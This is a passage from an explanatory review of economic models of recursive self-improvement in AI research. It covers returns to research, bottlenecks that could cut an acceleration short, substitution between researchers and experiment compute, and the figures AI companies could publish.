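If compute limits progress, then so does money, and companies cannot spend without limit on the hope of future gains. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on why he could not buy $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027. He explained that if the company did so and its revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or arrived a year late, it would go bankrupt. Deploying models brings in money for the next round of chips and shows developers where the models fail.

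However, investment might not grow at a steady rate. If AI takes over enough ordinary work, revenue could rise faster than companies now plan for, and AI could also speed up chip production. Erdil and Barnett expect this kind of acceleration, but they think it depends on automating much of the economy, not just AI research.

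## The case for an acceleration that is temporary or narrow

AI could speed up AI research considerably and still bring AGI only slightly closer. The speed-up might run out, or it might improve some abilities and leave others behind. AGI has to do essentially all cognitive work, so its arrival depends on whichever abilities improve last. Suppose AI needs five more years of algorithmic progress at today's pace, while companies need four years to collect the data to train it for ordinary office work. If automation makes the algorithmic work five times as fast but doesn't speed up data collection, AGI arrives in four years instead of five.

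The growth equation can't represent this, because it uses a single number, A, to describe all of AI's software. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add two models, one that divides up AI's abilities and one that divides up the work of training an AI system.

### Better algorithms without broader abilities

Narrow capabilities, in their terms, help to improve algorithms, while broad capabilities produce economic value. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so the feedback loop can run at full strength even if AI improves little at other work.

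Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from better algorithms. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency always raises them by the same percentage, they accelerate along with the algorithms. But suppose this pass-through shrinks as algorithms improve, in proportion to A^(−s). Then

growth rate of broad capabilities ∝ A^(αλ−β−s)

and broad capabilities accelerate only if αλ − β is greater than s. In the earlier worked example with labour as the only input, αλ − β is 0.5, and the tenth doubling of efficiency takes only about 16 days. If s is 0.6, broad capabilities are by then improving at about half their original pace.

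The pass-through could shrink if larger training runs are enough to beat people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work, which lacks suitable data. Computers already outperform people on many well-defined optimisation problems. But the pass-through shows no sign of shrinking so far. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude, so Cunningham and colleagues guess that the pass-through is roughly constant. This is only weak evidence, because an ability that the index's benchmarks don't test could fall behind without lowering the score.

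They still think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. "Narrow" may be misleading, though, because the acceleration would probably cover much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and it would affect the real economy.

### Growth spurts

A speed-up can also run out because AI helps with only part of the work of training a model. Suppose training has two necessary parts whose compute costs add up, and AI improves only one of them. If A1 is the efficiency of the unassisted part and A2 that of the assisted part, overall efficiency is given by

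1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Let both start at 2, so that A is 1. The table shows what happens as the assisted part improves and the other stays the same.

| Gain in the assisted part | Overall efficiency (A) | Assisted part's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 1% |

Even an infinite gain in the assisted part would only double overall efficiency. The last column also shows the percentage rise in A when the assisted part improves by another 1%. After a hundredfold gain, that rise is a fiftieth of what it was at the start, and the feedback loop has weakened by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

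In practice, people would keep improving the unassisted part. Overall progress would then return to roughly the pace of that part, at most one doubling ahead of the old trend. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume, one doubling equals less than four months of progress. A laboratory that measured only the assisted part would still report a hundredfold improvement.

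Hardware also limits some gains. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying matrices. If it runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its efficiency. Nathan Lambert expects many of the coming gains to be of this kind. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that AI agents will make models run at close to the limits of the hardware, and that the easy efficiency gains will take only a few years to capture. Designing chips and models together could then improve efficiency by further orders of magnitude, but more slowly.

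Adding up the resources that two parts need is a pessimistic way to combine them, though, because many improvements multiply. If cleaner data halves the compute a model needs and a better training method halves it again, the model needs a quarter of the original compute. A hundredfold gain in one such factor raises overall efficiency a hundredfold, and the loop doesn't weaken until the gain reaches a ceiling. How long an acceleration lasts therefore depends on which improvements AI makes, and outsiders have little data on that.

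### Cheaper AI that can do no more

AI research might also stall on tasks that AI cannot do at all. Under the standard growth equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

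His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform, from efficiency, AI's output per unit of compute on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already perform, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

Suppose AI gets cheaper to run but never learns a new task. Work on the automated tasks becomes almost free, and all the human researchers move to the rest. Research effort then approaches a ceiling:

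maximum research effort = L / H^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, H is the share of research work that only people can do, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0, extra output on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 for σ, from an economic model by Epoch AI. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the same people would achieve without AI.

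| Share of work only people can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 2,200 times |

For progress to keep accelerating, the automated workforce and this ceiling both have to rise fast enough. Let η (eta) be the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology improves by 1%, and μ (mu) the percentage by which the human-only share falls. With λ and β as before, acceleration sustains itself only if

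λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The lower ratio determines how progress behaves in the long run. If the capability ratio, on the right, is below 1, cheaper AI produces a burst of research that fades as human work becomes the bottleneck. If the efficiency ratio, on the left, is below 1, AI can perform more and more tasks, but there is too little AI labour to spread across them.

Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so efficient AI that remains limited to the same tasks looks like the less likely failure. The capability condition alone fails in 7% of his simulations, and the efficiency condition alone fails in 37%.

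To derive the capability estimate from METR's time horizons, however, Tadepalli makes the strong assumption that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none that are longer. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining work. On this measure, a ten-minute decision about which experiment to abandon counts as automated as soon as AI can do ten-minute programming tasks. If short decisions like this are among the hardest to automate, the estimate is too high. The model also omits experiment compute, which makes it too optimistic, and the possibility that AI develops better research judgement than any person, which makes it too pessimistic.

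### The abilities that might fall behind

The models leave open which abilities would lag. Two of the best-known sceptical positions are similar on this question. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay places AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet, according to Thompson's (2026) summary in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

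Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns the economy. They expect organisations to take decades to adapt to AI, just as factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power. Slow adaptation could delay AGI's effects without delaying AGI itself.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Narayanan distinguishes between recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence, and argues that none of them implies any of the others. A company might announce that an AI had built its successor when the AI had only generated many small changes, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning a trial-and-error search for better training settings. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve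 AI would be a far greater achievement.

Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to help mainly with qualities that are easy to verify, such as speed and efficiency. Creativity is hard to verify, and he thinks current models lack an ability that people rely on for it, which is to gradually find better ways of representing a hard problem and carry them into the next day's work. He calls these ideas hypotheses that need testing. His team has more direct evidence about reliability, which covers whether an agent succeeds consistently and detects its own mistakes. Over about two years, agents' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

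His position on self-improvement has become more open. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes an earlier statement that he and Kapoor did not expect it to be "an exception to these patterns". In the keynote, he says their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and that self-improvement could cause one.

Narayanan also said that AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. That claim became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. His distinction between easy and hard verification is easier to defend, because other people or a computer can check a proof.

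Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from his experience of building language models. In March 2026 he argued that agents do well at improving one measure at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks that in the stages after a model's initial training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in achieving the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. He also doubts that one researcher could find useful work for 300 or 400 agents a day, and expects the AIs that take over the researcher's role to have the same problem.

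By September he accepted that designing and running experiments would soon be ten times faster, but he did not expect the same speedup for forming hypotheses and building intuition (*Where I stand on RSI*, 2026). In October he said it was reasonable to expect AI to automate research on architectures and data selection for today's kind of models within two or three years. He still doubts that this will make the models "dramatically different in nature".

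None of this means Lambert thinks AGI is far away. In his March essay, he allowed that the coming gains might produce a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, which he describes as the colloquial threshold for AGI. That is a lower bar than doing essentially all cognitive work, but it is an important milestone that progress could reach without a runaway loop.

AI may not learn to do research before it gains broader abilities, as Erdil and Barnett also argue. Lambert relays an AI-generated summary of three researchers' podcast predictions. One of them, Charlie O'Neill, expected AI to handle ordinary white-collar work within one or two years, but thought a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity would take five to ten. John Schulman expected AI to be an adequate remote worker in about a year and the tenfold rise to come in about two.

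### When the bottleneck becomes the target

Bottlenecks attract more effort because they become the most valuable thing to work on. In the two-part example, the unassisted part accounts for 99% of the cost after a hundredfold gain in the assisted part, so a laboratory would move people and agents to it. If the researchers had been split evenly between the two parts, moving everyone to the bottleneck would double the labour on it. With λ = 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, the bottleneck would at first improve about 1.5 times as fast, even if AI could not help with it. If AI could help, the acceleration might continue.

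Companies now build simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks such as analysing a corporate takeover. A human expert designs each task and the criteria for success. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), by the blogger invertedpassion, argues that AI agents are starting to improve every part of this process, including the interviews with the expert. Lambert thinks that many of these training environments are poor but fixable, so there is plenty to gain. Producing them faster would spread the acceleration to ordinary work, although invertedpassion still expects the resulting AI to be uneven.

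Under Tadepalli's capability condition, human work does not have to disappear, as long as its share keeps shrinking fast enough. With his central values, each doubling of cumulative research cuts that share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research effort 11-fold.

But if 10% of research work can never be automated and λ = 0.6, unlimited AI labour on everything else could make software progress at most about 35 times as fast at σ = 0.61, and only about four times as fast at σ = 0. Diminishing returns would then gradually eliminate the gain. A temporary acceleration could therefore be small or very large, and a large one might be enough to reach AGI if AGI would otherwise be only a few years away.

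More research cannot remove every limit. A kernel can't run faster than its chip allows, and some data takes time to collect in the physical world. Agents also need a way to tell whether they have made progress on a bottleneck, and progress is hard to judge in the skills that Narayanan and Lambert expect to lag. Still, two of the researchers behind the growth-spurt model, writing for METR, do not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

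A single discovery could also turn narrow progress into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that finds, while optimising its benchmark scores, an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating the model as it works. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees with sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Lambert lists continual learning among the advances that better optimisation may not deliver. He has also said that he would change his mind if AI made foundational breakthroughs of the kind that require imagination.

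## How fast new algorithmic gains get harder to find

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, Naam's objection and Tadepalli's model all depend on the returns to research, λ/β in the growth equation. Researchers can't observe this ratio directly, so they usually estimate it by dividing the historical growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure, and this method is valid only under a condition that AI research may no longer meet.

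### Why growth has to be steady

Let g_A be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues derive from the growth equation how the pace of progress itself changes:

growth rate of g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

Extra research speeds up algorithmic progress, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. If the pace of progress is steady, these effects cancel out, and g_A / g_R equals λ/β.

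Suppose the true returns are 2 and a laboratory doubles its research effort once a year. Its efficiency then doubles twice a year, and dividing efficiency doublings by effort doublings correctly gives 2. If the laboratory starts doubling its effort twice a year, efficiency eventually doubles four times a year, but at first it still doubles only twice. The ratio at that point is 1, half the true returns. The ratio can also overstate the returns. If the laboratory stops increasing its effort, efficiency keeps improving for a while and the ratio becomes infinite.

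The pace of AI progress has changed recently. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

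That could bias the ratio in either direction. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the gains from two years of ordinary research and unused compute arrived at once. In that case, the recent pace would make the returns look too high. But if research effort has surged and the efficiency gains have not yet followed, recent data would make the returns look too low.

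Research effort also needs a definition, because it combines people, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. If a laboratory spends 40% of its budget on people and 60% on compute, and doubles its staff and quadruples its compute in one year, research effort grows by 2^0.4 × 4^0.6, or about threefold. This avoids the bias of counting only staff. Another method subtracts the growth in prices from the growth in total research spending, but no existing price index fits AI research, where compute prices fall rapidly and wages do not.

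### Evidence from outside language models

The broadest evidence comes from older industries. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors to argue that steady progress there has needed ever more researchers. That trend means that β in the growth equation is above zero, but the returns, λ/β, are still above 1 whenever β is smaller than λ.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied software in *Estimating Idea Production*, the source of Epoch AI's figures for image recognition and chess. The chess figure of about 0.8 rests on the best data, from the engine Stockfish. They warn that simply dividing the growth rates overestimates the returns for chess, probably by a lot. For programs that solve logic problems, the 90% interval was 1.3 to 6.9, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for reinforcement learning (0.5 to 3.7) and for linear programming,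 a kind of optimisation (0.2 to 3.1), were too wide to show whether returns are above or below that threshold. For the productivity of the whole economy, they found remarkably weak statistical evidence that the usual measure of research input affects output.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarizes these software results as default returns of 1.25, uncertain by about a factor of ten. The default is slightly above the threshold, but the range includes values at which acceleration would quickly die out and values at which it would be very strong.

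### How fast AI software improves

Most calculations for language models start with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It fitted an equation to these results to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which means algorithms became almost three times as efficient each year. Extra compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

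Anson Ho, the lead author, reviewed this estimate and later ones in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. The later estimates include one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, one by Ho's group using the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and one by Aaron Scher, who tracked how the compute needed to reach a given score changed over time.

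| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%, with updated data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 to 3.5 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho's group, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho's figure of 10 is his best guess for the whole training process, including the post-training that turns a raw model into a reasoning model. The other figures mostly reflect pretraining, because companies publish very little about post-training compute. Ho says his guess might change from day to day. He also accepts a serious criticism of his 2024 paper, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, growth could be up to nine times slower.

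A rate of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe if better algorithms are the only cause, because the two models don't look that different. He suspects much of the gain came from better data, and experiments by Patel and Han support him. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published in September 2026, they trained small models with combinations of recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient.

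If those two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below the rates in the table, although Patel and Han used only public methods and small training runs. Data also complicates the estimate of returns. AI companies spend billions of dollars on it, and an estimate that counts the resulting efficiency gains but leaves this spending out of research effort will make the returns look too high.

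### Gains that appear only at scale

The size of the training runs matters because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

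Most of the components improved efficiency less than twofold. With all of them, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so this method exaggerates their combined effect. Even with published estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, such as better data, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

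They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, contributed another 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

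Some algorithms help more at larger scales, which makes historical rates of progress harder to extrapolate because growing gains from an old invention can look like the results of new research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A new design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. If a company adopts the design and then scales up, its measured advantage over the old design will grow almost fourfold, even if its researchers discover nothing else. In a software intelligence explosion, compute stays fixed, so this source of growth would disappear.

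The measured rate also depends on which older model serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network at a time. Their algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the growth rate is zero when measured against ordinary transformers, because the gain over those is always about twofold.

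Scale dependence also makes small experiments less informative. If an idea helps only in large models, a small test may show a negligible gain or even a loss, and the laboratory may abandon it. Josephson says in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. A commenter on the article replied that careful research could in principle predict large-scale gains from small tests, so the question is how predictable those gains are in practice.

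Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then find better algorithms but have to wait for more chips to use them. But they suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for different ones.

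Davidson accepts that scale dependence counts against an explosion, but thinks the effect is small if, as he guesses, companies measure progress against a baseline they update every few months. If a laboratory compares this quarter's methods with last quarter's at the same compute, both sets of methods already include the transformer, so the comparison measures only new discoveries. This removes most of the distortion from old inventions, but it doesn't show how many new discoveries the laboratory would make if its training runs stopped growing.

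Gundlach and colleagues' results are also uncertain. Their estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so small errors in the measured trends could change it considerably. One critique, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments left out, including new attention methods and optimisers. Gundlach replied that the study covers only innovations up to 2023 and that he considers the newer ones important. The study's figure of 2.1 times a year is therefore a poor estimate of the current rate, but the warning about extrapolation still applies.

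Ho thinks these findings have opposite effects on the estimated returns to research. The estimate roughly doubles if efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold and research effort grows as before. But the returns to research alone are lower if much of the efficiency growth came from larger training runs. After his review, Ho considered a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still gave about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

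### Does one better model pay for the next?

Cunningham and colleagues use these estimates to test whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself. It can if

returns to research × research gain per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The estimate of returns to research effort assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Ho and colleagues found. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so research effort has also roughly tripled each year, however the two are weighted. The returns are therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

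The figure of 6.5 describes how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms. It is the slope of a line fitted to ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute. Applying it to algorithms means assuming that a 1% gain in efficiency is worth as much as 1% more compute. Raising the ECI score by one point then requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

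When algorithms become 15% more efficient, the next improvement is harder to find. With returns of 1, keeping up the pace takes 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher increases research effort by more than 15%, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

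This falls short of 15%, but the comparison depends heavily on the returns. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Returns to research | Yearly gain in efficiency that implies them | Research gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 31% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3 times | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 9 times | 8% | 1.1 |

The loop is far too weak to sustain itself at returns of 0.5 but does so at 2, with the threshold at about 1.8, which corresponds to a sevenfold yearly gain in efficiency. Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain, while most of the pretraining estimates are below sevenfold, so the disagreement about the rate of software progress is large enough to change whether the loop sustains itself.

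The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes people's productivity, which is one part of research effort. If labour's share is 0.4, as in the earlier examples, a fourfold gain in productivity raises research effort only 1.7-fold, or about 3.5% per point. At returns of 1, the strength of the loop drops to 0.23, close to the top of Naam's range. Sustaining the acceleration would then require returns above 4.

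But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the latest models would add 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

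The assumption that research effort triples each year may also be out of date, because it leaves out growth in the inference used for research. Suppose this inference made up 10% of research spending and grew 100-fold in six months, while staff and experiment compute kept tripling each year. Research effort would then grow 2.6-fold in those six months instead of 1.7-fold, and the ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.6. But growth would no longer be steady, so the ratio would not measure the returns.

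Cunningham and colleagues also stress that they have almost no evidence on the research gain per point, and that the 6.5 figure may not apply to algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Still, the calibration narrows the dispute to a few numbers that laboratories could measure.

Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up should use the evidence from late 2026 to raise their estimate of at least one link in the loop. If AI provided much more research labour, the gain in labour per ECI point is higher than people thought. If it didn't, the same research effort produced more progress than expected, so the returns to research are higher. Davidson prefers the first explanation, so he raises his estimate of the returns only a little. A third possibility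 is that a backlog of research and unused compute produced gains all at once, as gw suggests for OpenAI. The speedup would then be weak evidence of how strong the loop will be later.

### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could collect and share. They consider three most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided among its inputs, and how much AI contributes directly to research, for example the share of technical advances it produces. The table gives their main requests.

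| Figure | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of compute | How far progress depends on larger training runs |
| Staff numbers, by seniority and by role | Growth of human research labour |
| Spending on experiments and on inference for research, by area and over time | Growth of the other research inputs |
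| Total research spending, with the company's own price index | Research effort, by a second method |
| Post-training compute and spending on data | Progress beyond pretraining |
| Results of AI working alone on real training problems, compared with people and mixed teams at the same cost | AI's direct contribution to research |
| Randomised trials that give researchers models of different ability | Research gain per ECI point |
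| Progress by teams with randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute | How well labour can replace compute |

The last of these would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Companies have started to release more data on their models' loss over time. OpenAI published its record first, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, included Anthropic's. Loss depends on both algorithms and the size of training runs, so these records show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing only if the compute used to train each model is also known. Kaplan points out that they also leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and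 solve scientific problems.

Competition discourages companies from publishing the rest. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its loss record because it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

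## Whether more research labour can make up for limited experiment compute

Estimates of the returns to research come from years in which laboratories added researchers and chips together. Automation could suddenly give a laboratory the equivalent of a thousand times as many researchers, while its stock of chips grew only a few-fold a year. How much this would speed up progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

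### The formula and its ceiling

Economists usually describe this trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it is

R = [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

R is research effort, L labour and E experiment compute, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α is labour's share of research effort at today's mix. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, research needs labour and experiment compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. At a very high σ, researchers could work out almost everything by thought alone. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the simpler R = L^α × E^(1−α) used so far.

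Below 1, there is a ceiling. With unlimited labour and a fixed stock of chips, research effort can rise to at most

maximum R = 1 / (1−α)^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives equal weight to labour and compute and assumes that progress is proportional to research effort (λ = 1).

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
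| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, research moves at nearly the same pace whether the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.8 or 1, but with a thousand times the labour, the pace differs by a factor of four. Experience with today's AI assistants is therefore a poor guide to what millions of automated researchers would achieve.

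The results also depend on the weights given to labour and compute. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, uses an estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute and an elasticity of 1. On this estimate, if everyone at a laboratory worked ten times as fast, progress would be 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. Tripling the number of chips, which companies now do roughly every year, would make progress 1.6 times as fast.

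Ho and Whitfill give labour a smaller weight in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They guess that compute is 59–75% of research spending, which leaves about a third for labour. Ten times the labour then makes progress only 2.2 times as fast, and at an elasticity of 0.8 the ceiling on the speedup drops from 16 times to 5 times. Spending shares are a good guide to these weights only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. If good researchers are hard to find at any salary, labour's weight is higher than its share of the budget.

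A lower elasticity also makes the initial jump from automation smaller. The earlier example assumed a labour share of 0.4 and an elasticity of 1, and a thousandfold increase in labour made research about 16 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.8, the same increase makes research about five times as fast, and with 0.7, about three times.

Even with a low ceiling, automation would bring AGI somewhat closer. Suppose the ceiling is 5, the returns to research are 1, and the supply of chips keeps growing at its old rate. Once labour is abundant, research effort grows only as fast as experiment compute, so software progress eventually slows to its old rate. But software stays about 2.3 doublings ahead of the old trend, which is about a year and a half of progress if efficiency triples each year. With a ceiling of 16, it ends up about two and a half years ahead.

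### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu put this production function into the growth equation to find when automated research on a fixed stock of chips would lead to explosive growth. If σ is above 1, the condition is λ/β > 1, as if labour were the only input. If σ is exactly 1, it is αλ/β > 1. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Even a fixed team of human researchers would then make accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

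Even an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labour and compute may not be enough for progress to keep accelerating, which requires returns to research above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of those returns were between 1.2 and 1.9. With labour's share at a third, the estimates have to be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies respond to prices. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the size of the response reveals the elasticity:

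ln(E/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose researchers become ten times as expensive relative to chips. At σ = 0.5, a company responds by using about three times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of the budget falls. At σ = 1, it uses ten times as much, and the budget shares stay the same. At σ = 2, it uses a hundred times as much, and compute takes up most of the budget.

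Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using as the price of compute.

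Their baseline model treats research compute itself as the input. They also tried a second model, because a company that trains bigger models may need bigger experiments to improve them. In this version, the input is the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest models:

number of frontier-scale experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives reliable results for the full-sized model, x is 1,000.

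| Data used | σ if compute is the input | σ if frontier-scale experiments are the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Labour and compute are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but in the second model extra researchers are almost useless without more large experiments. The second model's main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar. That description is too generous to the baseline model, because the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the threshold.

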